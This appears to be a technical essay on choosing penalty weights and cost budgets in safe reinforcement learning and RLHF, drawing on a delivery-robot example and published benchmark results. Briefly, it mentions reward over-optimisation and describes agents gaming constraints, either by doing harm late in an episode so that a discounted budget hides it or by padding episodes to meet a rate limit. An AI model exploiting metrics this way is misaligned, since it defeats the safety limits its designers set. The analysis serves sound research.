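A limit on the trained model's KL divergence from its starting point avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the reward model's scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes early stopping and tighter KL limits as ways to prevent over-optimisation. The safe limit still depends on how accurate the reward model is, so it may change when the reward model is retrained, even though the units stay the same.

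### Fitting the weights to the reward model

OpenAI researchers took another approach in 2024 and recalculated the weights from the reward model's own scores. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add a safety term to the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness:

total reward = R(prompt, answer) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(prompt, answer)

Each φᵢ is a feature of the answer. Most features are probabilities, estimated by a language model, that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with care.

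The researchers generate several answers to each prompt, for example an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults and one answer that gives the forbidden content. The written policy determines how these should rank. The researchers then fit the weights wᵢ to make the *total* reward follow that ranking. If the reward model scores the forbidden answer 3 points above the ideal refusal, the safety term has to favor the refusal by more than 3 points. After retraining, the gap might be 6 points, and refitting would give larger weights. Doubling every reward-model score and every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so refitting can always compensate for a change of scale.

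Mu and colleagues report that the method worked with reward models that were overcautious and with others that sometimes scored unsafe answers highly. It scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety data and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. The method needs a good grader, though. On 518 hand-labelled answers, the largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

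Fitting adapts the weights to a particular reward model, but it doesn't set a limit on harm. The weights guarantee at most a correct ranking of the answers in the fitting data, and reinforcement learning may find answers unlike any of those. The researchers therefore evaluate the combined reward in an outer loop and change the fitting setup if necessary.

A simpler remedy is to standardise each reward model's scores over a fixed set of answers before weighting them. *PoEM* (2026) does this with four public reward models and then combines the scores in proportions such as 0.85 and 0.15. The mean and standard deviation are the same for every prompt, whereas in GRPO they vary. The effective weight depends instead on which answers are in the set, and each harmful answer again counts for more if such answers are rare.

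Developers can also apply the weight after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. With this design, a new reward model should require recalibration but not retraining the language model.

### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues argue that a well-chosen fixed penalty makes the multiplier unnecessary. They change two parts of Safe RLHF. Their cost model is a classifier that learns from harmless and harmful labels alone, without comparisons, and outputs a probability between 0 and 1. This gives the cost both a zero and a scale, although the probabilities still depend on the 2,500 examples used in training. Their objective is

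J_R − λ × max(J_C − d, 0)

This is the penalty on the excess alone that Wolf and colleagues studied, with λ in place of β.

Pandit and colleagues prove that if no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value and the penalty weight λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the budget by at most ε. The required λ therefore depends on the reward model's range. If R_max is 10 and ε is 0.05, λ must be at least 200, and a retrained reward model with scores up to 30 raises this to 600. The proof also assumes that the best policy within the budget has a reward of at least zero, which may not hold because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Requiring λ ≥ 2R_max/ε removes this assumption.

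Their experiments used λ = 20, chosen by trying several values. At R_max = 10, the theorem would then allow an excess of 0.5 on a scale that only goes up to 1, so this guarantee cannot explain the good results. Wolf and colleagues' bound suggests a reason for them, because it only requires λ to exceed the optimal multiplier, which can be far smaller than R_max/ε. But the optimal multiplier is also measured in the reward model's points.

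The other settings that Pandit and colleagues report suggest that λ works well only within a limited range. When λ varied between 3 and 10 during training, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, remained unsafe. At a fixed λ of 30, all the answers were safe, but many became much less helpful. That loss is surprising because the penalty should vanish once the budget is met. One possible cause is that the software checks the budget on each small batch of answers, so a model that meets the budget on average still receives the full penalty for batches that exceed it. A large λ would then push the model well below the limit.

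Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination of their two changes to separate the effects. The table gives the percentage of answers that human evaluators judged safe, on the team's own prompts and on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test set.

| Cost model | Training method | Own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0 | 57.0 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3 | 67.5 |
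| Classifier | Multiplier | 75.3 | 71.0 |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | **93.6** | **91.5** |

The fixed penalty beat the multiplier by 6 to 11 points with Safe RLHF's cost model and by 18 to 21 with the classifier. An independent safety classifier ranked the four versions in the same order on JailbreakBench. This is the best evidence in the paper for a fixed penalty, but the two cost models use different scales. The classifier's costs are probabilities, so they exceed a budget by less than 1, while Safe RLHF's raw scores can exceed one by several units. A multiplier whose step size suited the raw scores would therefore rise much more slowly with the classifier. If the step size was not retuned for each cost model, the third row understates what a multiplier can do.

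The settings list also gives the budget as −0.4 and −0.5, which no probability can meet. Pandit and colleagues probably reversed the sign, as Dai and colleagues' formula does. If the code used the numbers as printed, the penalty never switched off, and the method simply applied a fixed weight.

Pandit and colleagues object more generally that the standard guarantee for multipliers covers the average of all the policies that training passes through, and nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large language model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this kind of objection with a modified multiplier method and a proof about the final policy. It sets a separate threshold for each learned score, so the thresholds still need resetting when the scores are retrained. The fixed penalty has a limitation similar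 to the one its proponents criticise. As Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, it controls the average harm over many answers, not the harm of each one.

They also concede that "the choice of λ is task-dependent" and suggest that future work look for a penalty that adapts without becoming unstable. One complete training run took them about 235 GPU-hours, so trying each further value of λ takes a lot of compute.

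## How a change of task moves the right weight

Pandit and colleagues concede that the choice of λ depends on the task, and this is true even when every unit stays the same. A penalty weight works because it lies between two slopes of a task's trade-off curve. Those slopes can differ in another task, even if a delivery earns the same points and each contact still counts as one.

### A new map for the delivery robot

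Suppose the operator sends the delivery robot to a district where the most crowded streets have the most customers. The four policies make as many contacts as before, but A earns 140 points instead of 100, and B earns 90 instead of 80.

| Option | Contacts | Reward, old map | Reward, new map | New score at λ = 6 | New score at λ = 9 | New score at λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 140 | **80** | 50 | 20 |
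| B | 4 | 80 | 90 | 66 | **54** | **42** |
| C | 1 | 50 | 50 | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| D (stay home) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 6 the robot now picks A and makes 10 contacts. Going from B to A used to earn 3.33 points per extra contact and now earns 8.33. Going from C to B used to earn 10 and now earns 13.3. The range of λ for which the robot picks B has therefore moved from 3.33–10 to 8.33–13.3, so 6 is now too low. A budget of 4 still selects B.

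Whether choosing A is a mistake depends on why the weight is 6. If each contact really costs the operator 6 points, for instance in compensation, A is the better choice on the new map, because it earns 50 more points than B and its six extra contacts cost only 36. The weight should then stay at 6 in every district. But if the designer chose 6 only because it produced about 4 contacts, the weight has failed. Most of the experiments in this section use the weight in the second way, to reach a given level of cost.

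The rescaling rule cannot correct the weight here. A's reward rose by 40%, B's by 12.5% and C's not at all, so no single scale factor converts the old rewards into the new ones. Automatic normalisation has the same limitation. If σ is proportional to the robot's current reward return and the effective weight was 6 under B on the old map, the robot switches back and forth between A and B on the new map, as it did between B and C in the earlier example.

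A weight carries over to a new task when it lies in the working range of both tasks. The two ranges overlap between 8.33 and 10, so at λ = 9 the robot picks B on both maps. A weight near the top of the old range was more likely to carry over only because the new map made risky behaviour more profitable. If the crowded streets in the new district had fewer customers, a weight near the bottom would have been more likely to work.

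### Eight tasks, eight weights

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the right weight changes across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks for the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), and the other four are running tasks with a speed limit, each with a different simulated body.

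They trained PPO on each task with 25 fixed weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They ran each weight with ten random seeds for 35 million steps per run and averaged the results over the last 5% of training. Training also rescaled the cost's influence on the policy to match the reward's, so multiplying all rewards by ten would not change the effect of a given weight. Reward units alone therefore do not explain the differences between tasks.

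For each task, Spoor and colleagues then found the weight at which the smoothed cost curve crossed a chosen limit. This weight, which they call λ*, applies to the rescaled update, so it isn't measured in points per unit of cost.

| Task | Lower limit | λ* | Higher limit | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 25 | 2.31 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 25 | 4.33 |
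| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 400 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 400 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 400 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | 400 | 0.61 |

The same robot under the same limit of 25 needs a weight of 0.73 to push a box and 4.33 to press buttons. A weight tuned on Push would be about a sixth of what Button needs.

The right weight also moves when the task stays the same and only the limit changes. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raises λ* by a third on Circle and triples it on Push. Relaxing it from 25 to 400 roughly halves λ* for three of the running bodies and divides it by about 16 for Hopper. (Hopper's 0.07 is below the lowest weight in the sweep, so it seems to be an extrapolation.)

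A weight tuned for one training algorithm may also need retuning for another, even if the task and the limit stay the same. In a preliminary test on Circle, with 15 weights and five seeds, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with soft actor-critic and got a different, worse trade-off curve between reward and cost.

### Slopes along a single curve

λ* changes with the limit because the slope changes along the curve, and the shape of this change differs between tasks. On Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20, so tightening a limit in this region gives up a lot of reward. Beyond 20 it flattens, and allowing more cost barely helps. On Button, the slope is nearly constant over the whole range, so the agent's cost is very sensitive to the weight.

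Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. If that shape is real, no fixed weight would hold the cost near 300. Where a curve gets steeper as cost rises, the agent can always raise its penalised score by moving to a lower or higher cost, so it ends up well below that region or well above it. In the runs with a weight of 0.07, the average cost was 429 with a standard deviation of 199 across seeds, as might happen if some runs ended on each side. But results varied so much between seeds that the shape may be partly an effect of averaging and smoothing.

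Spoor and colleagues also found steeper curves for the running tasks than for the navigation tasks. This comparison is less informative because they plotted the curves in raw units, and the running robots earn thousands of points while the Point robot earns tens. They attribute the difference in steepness to this difference in scale. They also caution that a steep slope means that safety requires giving up more reward, not that the task is hard to learn.

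Because a method can do well on a flat part of the curve and badly on a steep part, they recommend testing each task at more than one limit:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5 and 400 |

The limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues and Ji and colleagues used in their benchmarks does not appear in the list.

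### Retraining with the best weight

After finding λ*, Spoor and colleagues trained new agents with the multiplier fixed at λ* and compared them with agents whose multiplier changed during training. Some of those agents used the simple update from the first section, which raises λ in proportion to the excess over the limit. Others used a PID update, a method from control engineering that also adds a term for the current excess, so that λ can change before the excess has built up. They ran all three methods on all eight tasks at both limits, with ten seeds.

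| Method | Average cost within the limit | Highest reward among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ* | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Simple multiplier update | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| PID update | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

These totals come from counting the average results that Spoor and colleagues report. On Goal with a limit of 25, no method stayed within the limit, though two exceeded it by only about 0.5. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best, and that the best method depends on the limit even within one task. They tried only one setting of the PID update, and the standard deviations are large enough to make many of the individual rankings uncertain.

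The fixed weight drew on 250 earlier runs on the same task, but the resulting cost still often missed the limit. On the four running tasks with a limit of 25, average costs were between 0.5 and 6.3, so the agents gave up reward they could have earned. Ant did worst, with an average return of −2,602 and a standard deviation of 6,697, whereas both kinds of multiplier gave returns above 3,300. When the limit was 400, the fixed weight on Ant exceeded it, with a cost of 506. On Circle, the weight that should have given a cost of 25 gave 4.75, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to smoothing the curve they used to choose the weight.

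A fixed weight can also earn a higher return than an updated multiplier. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, the fixed weight earned 4,089 points at a cost of 284, while the PID update earned 3,366 and the simple update 2,940. But the fixed weight's return had a standard deviation of 1,972, so some of its runs probably did much worse than the multipliers' average.

### From one robot body to another

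In this study, the right weight came closest to carrying over among the four running tasks. At a limit of 25, λ* was between 1.11 and 1.70 for bodies as different as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. The right weight for any one of these tasks was therefore within a factor of about 1.5 of the right weight for the other three.

Caution is warranted because Spoor and colleagues did not train one body with another body's weight, and the fixed weights in this group produced costs far below the limit, so the true λ* may lie elsewhere. The rescaled update may also pull the values together. At a weight of 1, the reward and the cost push equally hard on the policy, and above 1 the cost pushes harder. Agents may therefore switch from fast to cautious running at a weight near 1, whatever their body. The navigation tasks show that this effect, if it exists, isn't strong enough to make the values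 match across all tasks.

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) compared robot bodies without such rescaling. All six simulated robots had to keep average motor torque below 25% so that the motors would last longer. They trained PPO with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, and compared the results with their own method, RCPO, which adjusts the weight during training. The table gives average torque in percent, then reward, and omits the weight of 0.00001, which had little effect on torque.

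| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4 / 94 | 32.8 / 17 | 2.4 / 12 | 24.0 / 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6 / 3,364 | 13.6 / 824 | 17.8 / 266 | 25.2 / 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5 / 2,611 | 15.7 / 866 | 14.3 / 329 | 26.0 / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6 / 617 | 28.5 / 1,152 | 30.5 / 119 | 24.3 / 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8 / 2,990 | 13.9 / −0.4 | 13.9 / −2.4 | 26.7 / 1,547 |
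| Ant | 36.7 / 1,313 | 16.6 / 1,012 | 16.7 / 957 | 15.2 / 1,032 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 works well for Ant, cutting torque by more than half while keeping 77% of the reward, and a weight a thousand times larger does almost as well. At 0.1, Swimmer loses 83% of its reward and still exceeds the torque limit, while HalfCheetah meets the limit but earns no reward. RCPO found a much better balance between reward and torque on both of these tasks, although HalfCheetah ended slightly above the limit.

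Tessler and colleagues suggest that robots earning high rewards need larger penalties, while the same penalties can badly distort the behaviour of robots earning low ones. The rescaling rule predicts this, but HalfCheetah's collapse at 0.1 fits it poorly. The torque figures also fit poorly, because at 0.1 the four robots with the highest unpenalised rewards all met the limit, while the two with the lowest, Humanoid and Swimmer, did not. The torque each body needs to move at all probably matters as well as the size of its reward.

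The results are also too rough to locate each robot's working range. Walker2d met the limit without any penalty, so its optimal multiplier may be zero, yet RCPO earned less than a fifth of the unpenalised reward. Humanoid's torque barely responded to the fixed weights, and its reward nearly doubled at 0.1. Training lasted only a million steps, so some robots may not have finished learning. Tessler and colleagues also tested no weights between 0.00001 and 0.1, a gap of four orders of magnitude that may contain better weights for several robots.

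### From training tasks to unseen ones

So far, designers have applied the weight while training an agent on a single task. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied it after training, to a network that adapts to unseen tasks. The network's parameters stay fixed, and it works out what the new task requires from a record of its own attempts. A second output of the network predicts the cost of each possible action. The software then makes costly actions less likely:

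π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · e^(−λĉ(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the network normally gives action a, and ĉ(a) is the predicted cost of the next step, divided by the standard deviation of step costs in that environment's training data. The weight λ has no reward units, because rewards don't appear in the formula. It sets how far the policy may depart from its learned behavior to avoid a predicted cost. Suppose two actions are equally likely and one has a predicted cost one standard deviation higher. At λ = 1, the riskier action's probability falls from 50% to 27%. At λ = 10, it falls to about 0.005%.

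Kwon and colleagues tried weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. In DarkRoom, the agent searches a grid for a hidden goal among hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the Point and Car robots look for a goal with a broken distance sensor. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the running bodies have a speed limit that they must discover. The highest usable weight was the largest one up to which the final return stayed above 75% of its value without a penalty. From the weights up to that point, the researchers also chose one fixed value, the one with the fewest budget violations that didn't clearly lower the return. (In CarGoal no value met this rule, so they took the one that came closest.)

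They did all of this on training tasks, then tested the chosen weight on new ones. In the first three environments, the new tasks had goals and hazards near the edge of the arena instead of near the centre. In the other two, the new tasks had different speed limits. The last three columns give the share of test episodes that exceeded the budget.

| Environment | Highest usable weight | Chosen weight | No penalty | Chosen weight, on new tasks | Adaptive weight, on new tasks |
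|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 | 20.9% | 19.0% | **18.0%** |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 | 20.1% | 18.7% | **16.4%** |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 | 18.2% | 18.0% | **15.8%** |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 | 13.9% | **13.7%** | **13.7%** |
| Ant | 30 | 10 | 21.0% | **17.4%** | 18.4% |

The highest usable weight varies by a factor of 30, even though reward units play no part and each environment's costs have the same spread. A weight of 10 is usable for Ant but would stop the DarkRoom agent from doing its task. Differences between neighbouring values are less certain because the sweep tested weights about a factor of three apart, which makes 10 and 30 adjacent. PointGoal and CarGoal, which set the same task for two different robots, may therefore have nearly the same range. The highest usable weight is also a measure of reward, not safety, and in PointGoal and CarGoal a larger weight did not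 always mean fewer violations.

Within each environment, the chosen weight did carry over to the new tasks. It lowered the violation rate in all five environments and reduced the final return by at most about 5%. The clearest case is Ant, where the violation rate fell by 3.6 percentage points. It fell by only 0.2 points in HalfCheetah and PointGoal, and in HalfCheetah a weight of 0.3 has almost the same effect as no penalty. That weight was also the smallest in the sweep, so its selection in three environments is weak evidence that they share a right weight.

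The adaptive weight started at zero on each new task and changed after every episode according to the cost. Its average cost was lower than that of the chosen fixed weight in four environments, though in DarkRoom the two were almost equal. In Ant, it had a higher cost and a higher return than the fixed weight. It still depended on the environment, because its upper limit was the highest usable weight and its step size was proportional to that limit. These results are averages over three training seeds.

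### Changes in gravity and friction

A new map changes how much reward the robot can get, while a change in physics often changes how much harm it does. Suppose the delivery robot brakes late on a wet floor, so every policy makes twice as many contacts for the same reward.

| Option | Reward | Contacts, dry floor | Contacts, wet floor | Wet-floor score at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 20 | −20 |
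| B | 80 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 2 | **38** |
| D (stay home) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot switches from B to C, as it should, because B now makes 8 contacts. But a training algorithm would receive the same numbers if the floor were dry and the software logged each contact twice. In that case, the designer should halve the weight so that the robot keeps choosing B. The designer can't determine from the numbers alone whether to change the weight.

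Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues studied physical changes of this kind in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025). They trained the Point and Car robots on goal, button, push and circle tasks, and for each episode they drew new values of gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction, each between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested the robots with more obstacles and with values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5.

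Their comparison included six existing methods, all with a cost limit of zero and none with a fixed penalty on reward. These methods had the advantage of receiving the true physical parameters as inputs. Even so, constrained policy optimization and Saute, a method that tells the agent how much of its budget remains, kept costs low in the new conditions but gave up reward. The others, including PPO with a multiplier and RCPO, varied widely between runs and were sensitive to the change. The policies were no longer learning during the test, so their multipliers could not adjust. The number of obstacles changed along with the physics, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects, and it used only three seeds.

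The proposed alternative has two parts. The first is a safety term in training, whose effective weight on the cost advantage in state s is approximately

λ(s) = α / (V_C(s) + ε)

where V_C(s) is the expected future cost from that state, α is a constant that the designer chooses and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a slippery floor doubles all expected future costs, the weight halves and the product λ(s)A_C stays about the same. This is the right correction when only the logging has changed. When the robot really hits twice as many people, it removes the extra caution that a fixed weight would have produced.

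The second part, called a shield, checks actions while the robot is running and doesn't use a weight. It estimates the current physics from recent movements, predicts where each candidate action would take the robot, and rejects actions that would bring it too close to an obstacle. The safety distance is in physical units, plus a margin that grows when the predictions have been poor. With both parts, the robots combined high reward with low cost on all the tasks under the new conditions, and either part alone did somewhat worse. The shield needs a usable model of the robot's movements, which Kwon and colleagues trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes.

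## What a cost budget is and is not invariant to

On the delivery robot's new map, the range of suitable weights shifted, but a budget of 4 contacts still led the robot to choose B. Supporters of budgets expect this to hold widely. In OpenAI's summary, designers who use constraints pick outcomes and let algorithms work out the trade-offs. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a safety rule applies whatever the agent is building, and add that a reward function for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads.

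Their conjecture is about the cost function, which defines what counts as harm. A budget also includes a numerical limit, d, which can stop making sense in a new setting even when the cost function still applies.

### What multiplying the rewards cannot change

One part of the claim has a short proof. Write Π_d for the set of policies within budget:

Π_d = {π : J_C(π) ≤ d}

1. The reward doesn't appear in this definition, so no change to the rewards can add a policy to the set or remove one.
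2. Let π* be the best policy in the set, so that J_R(π*) ≥ J_R(π) for every π in Π_d. Multiplying both sides by a positive constant ρ gives ρJ_R(π*) ≥ ρJ_R(π), so π* is still the best.
3. Dividing by ρ reverses the step, so no policy becomes the best that wasn't before.

The optimal multiplier does change, from λ* to ρλ*, but the designer never has to know it.

The first step holds for any change to the rewards. The other two hold only for changes that keep the in-budget policies in the same order, such as multiplying every reward by a positive constant. The new map also kept that order, so it caused no trouble. Suppose the operator adds a bonus for gentle deliveries, which raises C's reward from 50 to 85. Under a budget of 4, the robot switches from B to C, but no bonus could make it switch to A, which is over budget.

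Clipping can also reorder the policies within the budget, because it doesn't scale every reward by the same factor. One delivery worth 20 points earns more than three worth 5 each, but after rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, the three deliveries earn 3 points and the single one earns 1. A per-step bonus can also reorder policies when episodes can end early, which is why the robot stayed home under a budget of 4.

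The proof is about the optimal policy. A training algorithm may still fail to find that policy after the rewards are rescaled, depending on how the multiplier changes during training.

### Changing the units of cost

If every cost becomes b times larger and the budget stays at d, the condition bJ_C ≤ d is the same as

J_C ≤ d/b

If the robot's software logs each contact three times, a budget of 4 logged contacts allows only 1.33 real ones, and the robot switches from B to C. If a new sensor instead misses two of every three contacts, the same budget allows 12 real contacts. The robot then chooses A and makes 10 contacts, of which about 3 are logged.

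Safety Gym leaves this choice of units partly to its users. At each step it outputs a separate cost for every kind of unsafe object, plus a combined cost, which users can set to be either the sum of the separate costs or 1 if any of them is above zero. A robot that stands in a hazard while touching a vase gets a cost of 2 under the first setting and 1 under the second, so a limit of 25 is stricter under the first.

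Ray and colleagues used the second setting and one limit for everything, so a step in contact with a moving object uses as much of the budget as a step in contact with a vase. The designer has avoided weighting harm against reward, but has still weighted these two kinds of harm equally. Giving each kind its own limit would avoid this, but the designer would have more limits to choose.

Even a careful paper can leave the unit of cost unclear. Ji and colleagues' main text describes the cost in the speed-limited tasks as the robot's speed, but an appendix describes it as 1 for each step in which the speed exceeds a limit. Over 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 would permit an average speed of 0.025 under the first definition and 25 steps of speeding under the second. Their results fit the second definition. Plain PPO's costs on these tasks go up to about 960, and the robots trained with a budget of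 25 clearly run.

### Longer episodes

Suppose the operator doubles the length of the robot's round, so that every policy earns twice as much and makes twice as many contacts.

| Option | Reward | Contacts | Score at λ = 6 | Within a budget of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 80 | No |
| B | 160 | 8 | **112** | No |
| C | 100 | 2 | 88 | Yes |
| D (stay home) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Doubling both columns doubles every score, so at λ = 6 the robot still chooses B. Under a budget of 4 it has to switch from B to C, so the weight is more robust than the budget to this change. (A robot that can alternate between policies can do slightly better than C alone by using B one day in three and C on the other two, which averages 4 contacts and 120 points.)

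Whether the budget has failed depends on what it stands for. If 4 contacts is the most that people on the route will tolerate in a day, the robot working longer gives them no reason to accept 8, and C is right. If the designer meant the robot to be about as careful per street as before, the budget should have gone up to 8.

### Discounted costs

A budget on discounted cost is a different requirement from a budget on the plain total, even when both use the same number. If harm is equally likely at every step, the discounted cost return is the rate of harm multiplied by

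Z(γ, T) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With no discounting, Z is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, it is nearly 100. So 25 contacts spread evenly over 1,000 steps give a discounted total of about 2.5, and a designer who kept the limit at 25 after switching to the discounted total would allow about 250 evenly spread contacts.

The result also depends on γ, which people usually choose for reasons unrelated to safety. At γ = 0.999, Z rises to about 632, and the same 25 contacts have a discounted cost of 15.8. A limit of 2.5, which allowed 25 contacts at γ = 0.99, then allows only about 4. Such a change affects a fixed weight less if the algorithm discounts rewards and costs alike, because Z then multiplies both the reward and the penalty.

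Discounted cost also depends on when the unsafe steps occur. At γ = 0.99, 25 consecutive unsafe steps at the start of an episode have a discounted cost of about 22, while the same 25 at the end have a discounted cost of about 0.001. An agent could therefore do nearly all its harm late in the episode and stay within a discounted budget.

Ji and colleagues define the cost return as a discounted sum and list γ = 0.99. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, that sum cannot exceed 100, but many of their reported costs are far higher. The reported figures must be undiscounted totals, so their limit of 25 presumably means 25 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues state that they sum costs without discounting.

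### Budgets as rates

Dividing by Z solves several of these problems at once. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, recommend doing this with indicator costs, which are 1 when the agent shows a given behaviour and 0 otherwise. For such costs,

J_C(π) = Z(γ, T) × P(the behaviour occurs at a step)

where the probability covers all the steps the agent takes, with later steps weighted down if there is discounting. Dividing both sides of J_C ≤ d by Z turns the budget into a limit between 0 and 1:

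P(the behaviour occurs at a step) ≤ d/Z

A total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps and a discounted total of 2.5 at γ = 0.99 both become a limit of 2.5%. In practice, Roy and colleagues average the cost over a batch of experience, weighting every step equally. They keep the discount only in the network that predicts future costs, where it helps with numerical stability.

The method was developed with the video game company Ubisoft for characters that have to meet several requirements at once. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. A designer can write these requirements as limits of 10%, 1% and 1% on the time spent violating them, without training an agent first.

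An indicator also makes it easy to ask for the opposite behaviour. To make the agent look at the marker, the designer counts the steps on which it isn't looking and limits those. Flipping the sign of an ordinary cost would turn a penalty into a bonus, which would have the same side effects as a per-step bonus when episodes can end early.

One weakness of a rate limit is that a robot can meet it by making the round longer. In the delivery robot's early-ending rounds, policy A finished in 40 steps with 10 contacts, a rate of 25%, and B finished in 60 steps with 4 contacts, a rate of 6.7%. A limit of 7% excludes A. But if the robot can follow A and then stand still until step 200, its rate falls to 5%, which is within the limit, even though it still makes 10 contacts. A budget of 4 on total contacts would rule this out. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their cost rate, the average cost per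 step over all of training, has a similar problem, because a much longer run can average away harm done early on.

Changing the number of steps per second can also change what a budget allows. Doubling it doubles the total cost of standing in a hazard for a given time but leaves the share of unsafe steps the same. For a bump that the software logs once, the total stays the same and the share halves. A limit on the share therefore suits lasting states, such as speeding, and a limit on the total suits separate events, such as bumps.

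Indicators also ignore severity, since a graze and a knockdown both cost 1. A designer can give knockdowns a separate, much lower limit, but the rate of such rare events is hard to estimate from a batch of experience. Roy and colleagues claim that the meaning of a limit is clear, provided that the limit is binding and training finds a policy that meets it.

### Limits that are too tight or too loose for a new task

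Both conditions can fail when the task changes. Suppose a street festival fills the robot's whole district, and every policy, including driving back to the charger, makes at least 5 contacts. No policy can meet a budget of 4, so the budgeted problem has no solution. The multiplier rises after every round of training, and the robot ends up minimising contacts with almost no regard for deliveries. With a penalty weight of 6, the problem still has a best policy, but the operator gets no warning that the safety requirement can't be met. A multiplier that keeps rising is a fairly clear warning.

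In a quiet suburb the budget is too loose instead:

| Option | Reward | Contacts | Score at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4 | 66 |
| B | 80 | 1 | **74** |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| D (stay home) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every policy is within the budget of 4, so the robot takes A and makes three extra contacts for 10 extra points. With the penalty weight, it takes B. The budget gives the robot no reason to be more careful, even though the new place makes that easy.

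The benchmarks show that the same cost limit can have different effects on different tasks. Ji and colleagues trained Doggo, the four-legged robot, on four tasks, each with a limit of 25. The table compares plain PPO with PPO plus a multiplier.

| Task | Cost of plain PPO | Cost with a limit of 25 | Share of plain PPO's reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 828.5 | 11.5 | 77% |
| Button | 189.3 | 0.8 | 1% |
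| Goal | 57.1 | 0.0 | 5% |
| Push | 32.7 | 0.0 | 9% |

On Circle, the limit is 3% of the cost plain PPO incurred, and the robot met it while keeping most of its reward. On Push, the limit looks lenient at 76%, but the robot kept almost none of its reward. Poor training is part of the explanation. In the last three tasks the robot ended far below the limit, so a better algorithm might have earned much more reward within it. But a designer who knew only the limit of 25 and plain PPO's cost would have guessed the order of difficulty wrong. The trade-off curves that Spoor and colleagues measured also support this, since the same limit can fall on a steep part of the curve in one task and a flat part in another.

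Making a task more cluttered has a similar effect. Safety Gym has one level with some hazards and another with many, and Ray and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 for both. PPO with a multiplier earned 35% of plain PPO's return on the first level and 13% on the second. They trained new agents at each level, so these figures show how much return agents lose under the limit at each level, not how well an agent transfers between them. Ray and colleagues suggest training on the first level and testing on the second as an open problem.

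### A policy that met its budget in training

The cost return depends on the environment as well as the policy, and training measures it only in the training environment. On the wet floor from the previous section, every policy makes twice as many contacts, so a robot that learned B on a dry floor under a budget of 4 makes 8. Nothing in the finished policy enforces the budget. The robot will become more careful only if it keeps learning and its multiplier keeps adjusting. A robot that learned B with a fixed weight also makes 8 contacts on the wet floor, so neither method has an advantage once training stops.

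A simple worst-case calculation shows how sensitive a total can be. Suppose that at each step the new environment leads to a different outcome from the old one with probability at most ε. By step t, the chance that the two runs have parted ways is at most tε, and a run that has parted may be unsafe at every later step. Adding this up over T steps, the expected number of unsafe steps can rise by at most

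ε × T(T − 1)/2

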